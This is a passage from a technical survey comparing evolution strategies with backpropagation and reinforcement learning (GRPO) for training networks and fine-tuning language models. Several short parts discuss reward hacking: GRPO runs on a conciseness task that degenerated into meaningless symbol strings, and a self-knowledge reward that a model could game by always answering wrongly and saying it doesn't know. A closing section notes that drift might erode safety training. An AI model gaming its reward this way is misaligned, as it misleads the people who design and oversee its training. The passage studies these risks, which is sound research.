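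There is some evidence that a distorted direction affects generalization. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues) found that recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, generalized worse and less consistently when trained with biologically plausible approximations to the gradient. However, the rule may matter less for how a network works internally. *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (Liu, Yang and Cueva) studied e-prop, a rule for recurrent networks based on eligibility traces. At similar accuracy, networks trained with e-prop had dynamics like those of networks trained with backpropagation. The paper also found that architecture and starting weights could matter more than the learning rule for how closely a network resembled brain recordings.

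## Evolution strategies and the smoothed objective

Evolution strategies (ES) send no error signal backwards, whereas random feedback still sends a distorted one. They copy a network many times, add different random noise to all the weights of each copy, score the copies, and move the original weights in the direction of the noise that went with higher scores. Training needs only forward passes and a score, so it works even when the score has no usable slope.

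### Deriving the update

ES maximize an average. Let θ be the list of weights, f the score, σ the size of the noise, and ε a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a bell curve. The smoothed objective is

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

where E means the average over ε. Its gradient doesn't require the slope of f:

1. Write the average as a sum over all possible weight settings x, with each f(x) multiplied by the probability of landing on x from θ.
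2. Moving θ changes these probabilities but not f(x). For a bell curve, the relative change in probability per unit of movement is (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ.
3. The gradient is therefore ∇J = (1/σ) · E[ε · f(θ + σε)].

A computer can only estimate this average from a limited number of copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, set out a version that researchers use to fine-tune language models:

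1. Draw N lists of noise, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for every weight.
2. Score each copy θ + σεᵢ.
3. Subtract the mean score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives Zᵢ.
4. Add (α/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ to the weights, where α sets the step size, and repeat.

The smoothed objective has a gradient even if f jumps. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the probability that a noisy copy answers correctly, which changes gradually as θ moves. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that the rate at which the slope of J changes has an upper limit proportional to 1/σ².

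### What smoothing favours

For small σ, one can expand f around θ. The first-order term averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. In the second-order term, only the curvature along each weight survives, which leaves

J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) · trace of H

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and its trace is the sum of the curvatures. At a maximum the curvatures are negative, so the extra term is a penalty, and it is largest at sharp maxima.

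Suppose there is one weight and the score has two well-separated bell-shaped peaks. One has height 1 and width 0.1, and the other has height 0.8 and width 1. Smoothing multiplies the height of a peak of width w by w/√(w² + σ²):

| σ | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.076 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

Above σ ≈ 0.076, the broad peak is the better solution under J, although it is worse under f. The second-order formula puts the switch at about 0.064 because it overstates the penalty on the narrow peak. Training may not reach the higher smoothed peak, because both peaks are separate maxima at these values of σ and the starting point can decide which one ES climbs.

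The switch happens at a much smaller σ when there are many weights. If the peaks have these widths in every direction, each direction contributes its own factor, and the switch happens at σ ≈ 0.0067 with 100 weights and at σ ≈ 0.00067 with 10,000. The critical σ is proportional to 1/√d, where d is the number of weights.

In the two-weight network, where training minimizes a loss, the smoothed loss has an exact formula:

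½(w1·w2 − 2)² + (σ²/2)(w1² + w2²) + σ⁴/2

The middle term is weight decay, a common explicit penalty on large weights. Gradient flow on the original loss keeps the difference w2² − w1² at 3.75, but on this smoothed loss the difference shrinks at a rate of 2σ² times its size. With σ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the network fits its example in about 10 steps, but the difference takes about 350 steps to halve. The weights eventually settle near (1.41, 1.41), where the network computes y = 1.99x instead of 2x.

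In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the same decay for a version in which two lists of numbers replace the two weights. They also prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), this kind of training finds approximately the flattest of the best solutions. The losses of deep networks are not convex, but the estimated trace also fell when the researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa.

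Flat and sharp solutions can compute the same function, as they do in the two-weight network, so this bias towards flatness does not necessarily lead to simpler functions.

### Evidence that solutions found by ES are more robust

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2018), Lehman, Chen and colleagues argued that ES do more than estimate the gradient of f. They first tested ES on two-dimensional landscapes, including one where the reward was high around a ring and zero in the hole in the middle. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the hole, because most of the noisy copies landed on the ring. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient ascent did. In other landscapes, large noise let ES cross a gap with no reward but kept them from following a path that became too narrow.

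In the larger test, networks with about 167,000 weights learned to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. The researchers compared ES with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best networks and mutates them, and with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. They trained ten controllers with each method to a score of about 6,000. They then made 1,000 noisy copies of each controller, with σ = 0.02, and divided the copies' median score by the original's. This ratio was significantly higher for ES than for either other method (p < 0.01).

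ES had trained with noise of exactly this size, so the test mainly confirms that ES achieves its own objective in a network of realistic complexity. The genetic algorithm had used noise of only 0.00224, since larger mutations destabilized it, but its controllers were less robust than those from ES even to noise of that smaller size. TRPO's controllers were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO adds no noise to weights. Lehman and colleagues left open whether robustness to weight changes also makes a controller robust to other changes, such as a noisier environment.

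### When the smoothed gradient becomes the ordinary one

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, replied that the distinction shrinks as networks get larger. Finite differences estimate slopes by moving the weights and dividing the change in score by the distance moved. With many weights, random perturbations have nearly the same length, about σ√d, so this division rescales every copy's contribution by almost the same amount. The two methods then give nearly the same update, apart from its overall size.

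Smoothing may still matter despite this result. The length σ√d can be large even when σ is small, and finite differences over long distances also measure an average over a region. Raisbeck and colleagues say that the shared update matches the ordinary gradient only if σ is small. They think ES is unlikely to work well otherwise, but they offer no experiments to test this.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, work out how small σ has to be. If σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2) as networks grow, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient of f. The proof allows f to have jumps, as long as it is smooth near the current weights and neither the gradient nor the overall length of the weight list grows with d. A cubic function shows why the threshold is there. The smoothed gradient of a cubic differs from the ordinary one by σ²/2 times the slope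 of the trace of H. The trace adds up d curvatures, so this difference can grow like σ²d. There are three cases:

- If σ shrinks faster than d^(−1/2), the difference vanishes and ES follow the ordinary gradient.
- If σ shrinks exactly as fast, the difference stays at a fixed size.
- If σ shrinks more slowly, the difference can grow without limit.

For a quadratic function there is no difference at all, because the trace of H is the same everywhere.

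The theorem accompanies a method called EGGROLL, which makes ES practical for large models. Ordinary ES need a separate full-size noise matrix for every copy. EGGROLL builds the noise for an m × n weight matrix from two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns:

1. Each worker draws A and B and forms the noise E = ABᵀ/√r.
2. It scores the network with weights M + σE, where M is the current matrix.
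3. The workers share only their scores. Each can rebuild all the noise from known random seeds.
4. Every worker adds the same score-weighted average of the noise matrices to M.

With r = 1 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. All the copies share the computationally heavy multiplication by M, and each adds its own correction, which takes little computation. This makes training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with many copies. Because the update sums the noise from many copies, its rank can exceed r. Sarkar and colleagues prove that even with r = 1, the update approaches the ordinary gradient as the network grows, under somewhat stricter conditions.

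### The noise that researchers use

For a model with seven billion weights, d^(−1/2) is about 0.000012. Dailey and colleagues use σ = 0.001 at that size, and Cho and Han use the same value for models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The table compares these choices with those for two smaller networks, the humanoid controller and an image network that Dailey and colleagues trained on MNIST.

| Network | Weights (d) | σ | d^(−1/2) | σ√d |
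|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST image network | 60,000 | 0.04 | 0.0041 | 10 |
| Humanoid controller | 167,000 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 8 |
| Small language model | 0.5 billion | 0.001 | 0.000045 | 22 |
| Larger language model | 7 billion | 0.001 | 0.000012 | 84 |

From the smallest network to the largest, σ falls 40-fold while d^(−1/2) falls about 340-fold, so σ has not shrunk fast enough for the theorem to guarantee that ES follow the ordinary gradient. But the theorem describes a limit, so a value of σ√d above 1 doesn't place a particular model in the third case. That value also depends on the scale of the weights, and the theorem assumes a scale that real models may not have. The effect of smoothing depends on how much f curves over a distance of σ√d. If most directions are nearly flat, the trace is small and so is the effect.

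How far the smoothed objective departs from the original in a large language model is therefore an empirical question. Experiments by Dailey and colleagues partly answer it.

### Better models from worse copies

Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Each update used 30 perturbed copies of the model, all scored on the same 800 problems. At first, many copies scored higher than the unperturbed parent. Partway through training, almost none did, but the parent kept improving. The same happened with another language model and with the MNIST network, which was trained with only 16 copies.

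Dailey and colleagues explain this paradox with three mechanisms. A simple landscape with 10,000 weights shows how they work together. The reward rises by 1 for each unit moved in one useful direction, but falls by half the square of the total distance moved. In this example, σ = 0.01, α = 0.002 and there are 25 copies.

| Move | Total distance | Effect of useful direction | Cost of curvature | Change in reward |
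|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical noisy copy | 1 | about ±0.01 | 0.5 | about −0.5 |
| The parent's update | 0.04 | +0.0016 | 0.0008 | +0.0008 |

The first mechanism is curvature, which makes every copy worse because each copy moves a long way, almost entirely in useless directions.

Second, the copies' relative scores still carry information. All the copies move almost the same distance, so their scores drop by almost the same amount, and subtracting the mean score removes that drop. The remaining differences depend largely on how far each copy moved in the useful direction. To test this in the language model, the researchers scored 300 perturbations at several sizes. Those that did relatively well at a small size mostly did so at a large size too, even where all the large ones were worse than the parent.

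The third mechanism is averaging, which keeps the useful part of the movement and partly cancels the useless part. The useless part shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number of copies. In the example, the parent moves 1/25 as far as a copy, so it loses 1/625 as much to curvature. Without averaging, the same step would lose about 0.02 to curvature, and the parent would get worse.

Smaller noise can produce copies that beat the parent, but training made less progress with it. Accuracy on a fixed set of problems jumps with tiny changes in the weights, and when σ is small, these jumps are larger than the real differences between copies. The best σ is large enough to limit the effect of the jumps and small enough to limit the effect of curvature. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies also worked, but not as well as the weighted average.

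In Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected update points along the gradient, so their results also fit the older view of ES as a noisy gradient method, although they call the process a new paradigm, different from gradient descent. The noise is so large that the seven-billion-weight model moves about 15,000 units in other directions for every unit it moves in the useful one. Its final weights could therefore differ greatly from those of a gradient-trained model, even if both methods followed the same average direction.

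The paradox also shows that J and f differ measurably at this scale. The average score of the copies estimates J, and late in the Sudoku run the parent's score was several standard deviations above that average. But the gradients of J and f can still be the same, as in the 10,000-weight example, where the two functions differ by 0.5 everywhere.

One experiment bears on whether the difference affects the trained model. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model to fill in 15 blank Sudoku cells over many turns. It solved 42.7% of test puzzles with σ fixed, 53.1% when σ fell gradually to a value above zero, and 28.1% when σ fell to zero. They attribute the last result to overfitting without the smoothing penalty, but the test set had only 32 puzzles. Dailey and colleagues' analysis also suggests another cause. As σ approaches zero, random jumps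 dominate the scores, but dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates just as large, so the weights may drift randomly.

### Two-point methods and forward gradients

The smallest version of ES uses a single perturbation, ε, in both directions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies this version to language models under the name MeZO. MeZO measures the loss at θ + σε and at θ − σε, divides the difference by 2σ, and multiplies the result by ε. On average, this product is the gradient of the same smoothed objective, and MeZO takes a step in the opposite direction. It recreates ε from a seed each time, so training takes no more memory than running the model. One 80-gigabyte processor could train a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion using backpropagation and Adam.

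On a 13-billion-weight model, the best MeZO variant came within one percentage point of backpropagation, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for backpropagation, though each step was much faster. The performance gap can be larger with little data. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports averages of 64.8% for MeZO and 73.0% for gradient-based fine-tuning on six tasks with 16 examples per class.

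Older theory predicted that methods like MeZO would slow down in proportion to the number of weights. Malladi and colleagues attribute MeZO's success to the fact that a pretrained model's loss is strongly curved in only a few directions. MeZO worked only when prompts made the task resemble the model's original training, so the results provide little evidence about training from scratch.

Cho and Han studied why some ES runs with right-or-wrong rewards seemed to need about 30 copies when MeZO needs only one pair. With two pairs, dividing by the standard deviation makes the update the same size however small the difference between them. Accuracy collapsed in all their tests with this normalization. Without it, accuracy never collapsed, and the model improved in all but one case.

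Forward gradients use random directions without smoothing the loss. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) describes how to pick a random direction v and compute the exact slope of the loss along it by applying the chain rule during the forward pass. Multiplying this slope by v gives an estimate of the whole gradient. In the two-weight network, the slopes for w1 and w2 start at −2 and −0.5. The direction (1, 1) has a slope of −2.5 and gives the estimate (−2.5, −2.5). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of −1.5 and gives (−1.5, 1.5). The average of these two estimates is (−2, −0.5), the true gradient.

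Forward gradients use the exact slope, so they leave the objective unchanged and add only noise. Unlike ES, they need a network with usable slopes. Malladi and colleagues suggest that MeZO may generalize better because its perturbations have a finite size and so penalize sharpness. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the two lists of numbers, a method equivalent to forward gradients left the trace almost unchanged, as gradient descent did, while perturbations of size 0.1 reduced it.

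### Evolutionary algorithms that resemble SGD

In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic claim a formal equivalence between SGD and some evolutionary algorithms. Their result covers greedy searches, which try random changes one at a time and keep the best. They explicitly exclude ES because ES combine many perturbations. The claimed equivalence applies in the limit of tiny steps and infinitely many tries, where the best change points along the gradient. This limit is far from practice, since by their calculation a random direction is very unlikely to fall within 30° of the gradient once there are more than about 100 weights.

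They argue that a search can still succeed because many directions lead to acceptable solutions. They trained a network of 9,854 weights to over 60% accuracy on MNIST with 20 tries per step. They also argue that averaging perturbations is probably counterproductive, but Dailey and colleagues found that the average beat the best single perturbation in a far larger model.

Kucharavy and colleagues also tested whether flat minima are useful in image networks trained with SGD. Networks in flatter minima were more robust to corrupted images, but they were no better at learning new classes of digit. The networks also differed in width, batch size and other settings, so flatness may not have been the cause.

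## Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning compared on language models

Language models offer the best direct test of whether a different training rule produces a different system. Researchers can train the same model on the same task with ES and with reinforcement learning until both score about equally well, then compare everything else. The usual gradient-based method in these comparisons is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats three steps:

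1. For each prompt, sample several answers, picking each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. Score the answers, subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Use backpropagation to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, within a limit on the size of the change.

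GRPO varies the answers of a single model, whereas ES vary the weights. Some GRPO runs also penalize KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

### The first results with billions of weights

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to adjust all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. The copies always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so their scores differed only because of their weights. On the arithmetic game Countdown, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning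 method.

That advantage depended on the reinforcement learning runs used for comparison. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same ES code with a different GRPO implementation. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 56.4% on Countdown with GRPO and 53.0% with ES. Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 14.8% for that model with GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, ES scored within about four points of GRPO in seven of eight comparisons and 22 points lower in the other. In a later version of their work, Qiu and colleagues describe ES as competitive with strong reinforcement learning methods on maths problems.

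Qiu and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-weight model to answer questions briefly. The score depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a short wrong answer could score well. The task was therefore a small test of reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. With a weak KL penalty or none, some GRPO runs ended up producing short strings of meaningless symbols. The ES runs never did this, even though they had no KL penalty. ES also changed the model less. At a score of 0.92, the ES models' average KL divergence from the original model was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for a GRPO setting that scored 0.91.

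Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoid such hacks because ES optimize the average score of many nearby models, and models close to a hacked solution usually score poorly. They also suggest that GRPO has more chances to find a symbol that happens to score well because it samples every token at random. They did not test these explanations directly, and their evidence comes from four runs per setting on one task. Even if the first explanation is right, averaging would not penalize a hack that still works after small changes to the weights.

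### Similar accuracy with very different weights

The most detailed comparison comes from Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, on Countdown, maths problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 200 training prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty. Training on one task at a time gave these accuracies:

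| Task | Original model | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

By Hoy and colleagues' estimate, ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO with 100 updates, and 11 times as much with 300.

They then trained one model on the four tasks in turn, using 100 ES updates per task because 300 damaged performance on earlier tasks. Final accuracy on the four tasks averaged 74% for ES and 75% for GRPO over three seeds.

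The weights differed far more than the accuracies. Hoy and colleagues found that the straight-line distance between the original and trained weights was 87 to 107 times larger for ES than for GRPO, depending on the stage of training. ES changed almost every weight, whereas about 88% of GRPO's changes were no larger than 0.00001. The stable rank of the changes, a measure of how many independent directions a matrix uses, was about 1,100 for ES and 60 to 103 for GRPO. The two methods moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions.

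Nevertheless, no barrier of poor performance separates the two solutions along the straight line between their weights. Hoy and colleagues averaged the final models' weights in three different proportions, and each mixture's accuracy was close to or above the average of the two models' accuracies in the same proportions.

Even with such a path, the models can behave differently outside the trained tasks. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points under ES and risen by 0.8 under GRPO. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The MMLU result is more reliable because the test has about 14,000 questions. The 3.7-point drop is about 520 questions, while the IFEval changes are only 12 prompts for ES and 7 for GRPO.

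### Most of the displacement is a random walk

Suppose the weights had no effect on the score, so that the copies' scores differed only by chance. The ES update, (α/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ, would still move the weights:

1. For any one weight, the sum Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ has a variance of ΣᵢZᵢ². This equals N, because ES divide the scores by their standard deviation.
2. Multiplying the sum by α/N reduces the variance to α²/N.
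3. Adding this up over all d weights gives an average squared length of α²d/N for one update.
4. The updates are independent of one another, so their average squared lengths add up. After T updates,

average squared displacement = α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and d is about 4.02 billion. For T = 100, the formula gives about 7,540, whose square root is 86.8. The measured displacement was 87.3. The formula also works for the later stages:

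| After training on | Total ES updates | Predicted ES displacement | Measured ES displacement | Measured GRPO displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula has no constants to fit. In a longer run of 500 updates, the squared displacement grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted in Qwen and 2.4% faster in a Llama model.

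The useful movement is tiny compared with the total displacement, as in Dailey and colleagues' experiments. For a reward that changes at a constant rate as the weights move, Hoy and colleagues' theory limits the useful movement to 0.075 over 100 updates, less than a thousandth of the total.

The random walk explains most of the geometry. With billions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including GRPO's. Two ES runs with different seeds should also end up almost perpendicular to each other, about 123 apart after 100 updates (87 × √2). The straight path between the solutions has no barrier because most of the distance between them lies in directions that hardly affect the trained tasks. Training on a meaningless score would move the weights nearly the same distance, so one can infer almost nothing from that distance about what a model has learned.

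GRPO's displacement levelled off within about 50 steps. When all the answers to a prompt get the same score, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, while ES keep amplifying chance differences between copies. Hoy and colleagues also lowered GRPO's learning rate steadily during training but kept the ES step size fixed, which probably contributed to the difference.

### Whether large displacement causes forgetting

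Abdi and colleagues argued that moving the weights further, as ES does, makes a model lose more of its earlier abilities. They trained the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The evidence is a correlation from one training task and one test of earlier abilities.

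Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, including Qiu, replied with broader experiments in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026). They describe the losses as drift that often reverses. In one example, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 updates and then recovered completely. Accuracy did not recover reliably, however. Over three runs, it ended 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. They also found considerable forgetting under GRPO when they trained a model on logic puzzles. Across all their settings, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO.

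Their more important result is that they could prevent most of the forgetting. One way was to use more perturbed copies. Another was anchored weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly back towards its original value after each update. They tested two versions, which differ in whether the pull grows with the distance from the original value. The table gives changes in percentage points after training a three-billion-weight model on Countdown:

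| Training method | Countdown | Average of six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ES, 30 copies | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| ES, 128 copies | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| ES, 256 copies | +48.4 | +0.3 |
| ES, 30 copies, constant pull | +44.3 | −0.9 |
| ES, 30 copies, pull that grows with distance | +43.8 | −1.0 |

Using more copies doesn't change the smoothed objective; it only makes the estimate of its gradient less noisy. The forgetting therefore seems to come mainly from the noise in ES, not from the objective or the lack of backpropagation.

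Even with 256 copies, the displacement was more than ten times GRPO's, yet the model's outputs on other tasks changed about as much as under GRPO. So displacement doesn't predict forgetting across methods, although within ES, shorter random walks came with less forgetting. Direction also matters, since Hoy and colleagues found that moving the weights along GRPO's direction damaged general abilities more than moving them the same distance along the ES direction or a random one.

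Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, also found that moving the weights a long way need not cause broad forgetting. In their four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but this was still only 2 to 4% of the overall size of the weights. The models mostly kept their performance on tasks outside training. Undoing most of the smaller weight changes also had little effect on the trained task.

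Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because Schweighofer and colleagues removed most of the forgetting while still training on only 200 examples. With 30 copies, forgetting can be severe. When Hoy and colleagues repeated their sequence of tasks with a three-billion-weight Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES as the model learned the other three tasks, but rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. They ran each method only once.

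### Coverage of correct answers

A model that rarely solves a problem on the first attempt may still solve it if given many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for a large k measures coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts.

Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO with equal computation. They trained three models on school maths problems and tested them on six tasks. They trained the fourth, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on harder maths and tested it on four maths benchmarks. The averages were:

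| Model | Pass@1: original | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: ES | Pass@32: original | Pass@32: GRPO | Pass@32: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

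For every model, GRPO did better on a single attempt, while ES had coverage 0.9 to 3.4 points higher. ES may preserve coverage only because the model learns less with them.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, provide evidence against that. They found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights. They also compared a seven-billion-weight maths model before and after training on each method, using three benchmarks to test it. ES gained 84 problems that the original model had failed and lost 24 that it had solved, while reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106 problems, the reinforcement learning model gave almost the same wrong answer every time, whereas the wrong answers after ES were more varied. The reinforcement learning model was a public one from another team, so differences in the training recipe may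 explain part of the gap.

GRPO can narrow coverage because it reinforces the correct answers it samples. Common correct answers are sampled more often, so they get more reinforcement, which leaves less probability for rare ones. Ba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why ES might do better. Suppose two perturbed copies solve a problem with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If each copy makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If a single model with the same average success rate, 0.5, makes two attempts, that probability is 0.75. However, ES training ends with one model. The proof that this model keeps the group's advantage assumes that its success rates stay close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies.

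Greedy decoding may also contribute to the broader coverage. In Qiu and colleagues' version of ES, a copy of the model gets the same score whether its top token is slightly or much more likely than the second, so training does less to concentrate the model's probabilities. If this is the main cause, the broader coverage comes from a difference in the objective, and a gradient method with a suitable objective might achieve it too.

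### Training on two separate outputs

Because ES need only a score, they can also train a model on one that compares its answers from separate conversations. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. The two replies together determined the reward:

| Factual answer | Model says it knows | Model says it doesn't know |
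|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

Park and colleagues reward correct answers as well as agreement because rewarding agreement alone could encourage reward hacking. A model could earn the maximum reward by answering every question wrongly and always saying that it doesn't know. Many models with similar weights could probably do the same, so averaging rewards across them, as ES does, would do little to prevent this.

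Before training, a three-billion-weight Qwen model said it knew the answer for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Park and colleagues measured how well the model distinguished the two kinds of question, with 0 meaning chance. Its score rose from 0.29 to 1.02, compared with 0.95 for the best of three commercial models. The improvement carried over to other data sets, other languages and invented facts that the researchers had taught a model beforehand.

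Park and colleagues chose ES because backpropagation can't carry a gradient from one conversation to another. But GRPO doesn't need such a gradient, since it could give the replies in both conversations their joint score and reinforce each reply separately. ES make this kind of training simpler, but a gradient-based method could use the same objective.

### Pretraining and safety-relevant behaviour

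All these comparisons began with models that backpropagation had already trained on large amounts of text. ES then moved the weights by a few percent, so the models probably kept most of their existing features. The results therefore concern the last stage of training and can't show whether a language model trained with ES from the start would develop the same features or generalize in the same way.

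Researchers have barely measured behaviour that matters for safety. The benchmarks mostly cover maths, general knowledge, reasoning and coding. The conciseness task and the self-knowledge experiment come closest, but neither tests whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests or deceives its users. Schweighofer and colleagues leave the effect of ES on safety training to future work. The model card for one of Hayes and colleagues' models, Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, warns that it had no safety training and that its behaviour outside English maths is unknown.

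The random walk is a specific reason to run such tests. It moves a model in directions that the training task doesn't constrain, so it could weaken earlier safety training without changing the task score. Because the drift differs between seeds, one safe run would not rule this out.

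## How far the alternatives have scaled

Training a network from random weights is a harder test than fine-tuning one that backpropagation has already trained, and most alternatives have passed it only on small images. The usual next step for image networks is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives 0.1% accuracy.

### Early results on ImageNet and Transformers

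Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically motivated methods on ImageNet in 2018. According to figures collected by Gong and colleagues, feedback alignment classified 6.9% of images correctly, about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy, and a common form of target propagation classified 1.7% correctly. Feedback alignment had reached 98.7% on MNIST, so success on small images was a poor guide to performance on larger ones.

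In *Direct Feedback Alignment Scales to Modern Deep Learning Tasks and Architectures*, Launay, Poli and colleagues (2020) applied direct feedback alignment to recommender systems, geometric data, language, and the generation of new views of a scene. It performed close to well-tuned backpropagation on many of these tasks, but the gap was larger for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They suggested rethinking common training practices for such architectures.

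Two years later, *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues, 2022) measured how the loss of Transformer language models falls with computation. It found no scale at which direct feedback alignment saved enough computation to make up for the increase in loss.

Direct feedback alignment saves at most about a third of the computation in a training step. Backpropagation takes three large multiplications per layer: weights by activities in the forward pass, weights by errors in the backward pass, and errors by activities to get the updates. Direct feedback alignment reduces only the second, which would allow at most about 1.5 times as many steps for the same computation. If the loss falls in proportion to computation to the power −0.05, for example, those extra steps lower it by only 2%, so direct feedback alignment is the worse choice if its less accurate updates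 raise the loss by more than that. It could still save time on hardware that updates all the layers in parallel.

### Forward-forward networks

Hinton's original forward-forward networks reached about 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and several methods from 2026 reach 91 to 92%. *HCL-FF* (2026) reports 91.7%, which is still lower than the accuracy of a backpropagation network with the same number of weights. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports 91.3% for a network with 107 million weights, of which 19 million are active at a time.

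Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, reached 91.8% and compared the method with backpropagation more carefully. Each layer in Chen's method learns a scale for its own goodness, and the final prediction combines several layers. Chen also trained the same eight-layer network with backpropagation, using the same training recipe and a classifier at every layer. The main forward-forward version was 2.4 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100.

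The gap may grow with the number of classes because the classes become harder to tell apart. On artificial data labelled by a random network, Chen's method went from slightly worse than backpropagation with 5 classes to 2 points better with 50. On photographs, more classes usually also means finer distinctions. Chen tested this on CIFAR-100 and found a gap of 11.4 points when training with its 100 classes and 8.0 when training with 20 broader groups of them. But these runs lasted only 50 passes through the data, and the gap with 100 classes halved with longer training, so the evidence is weak.

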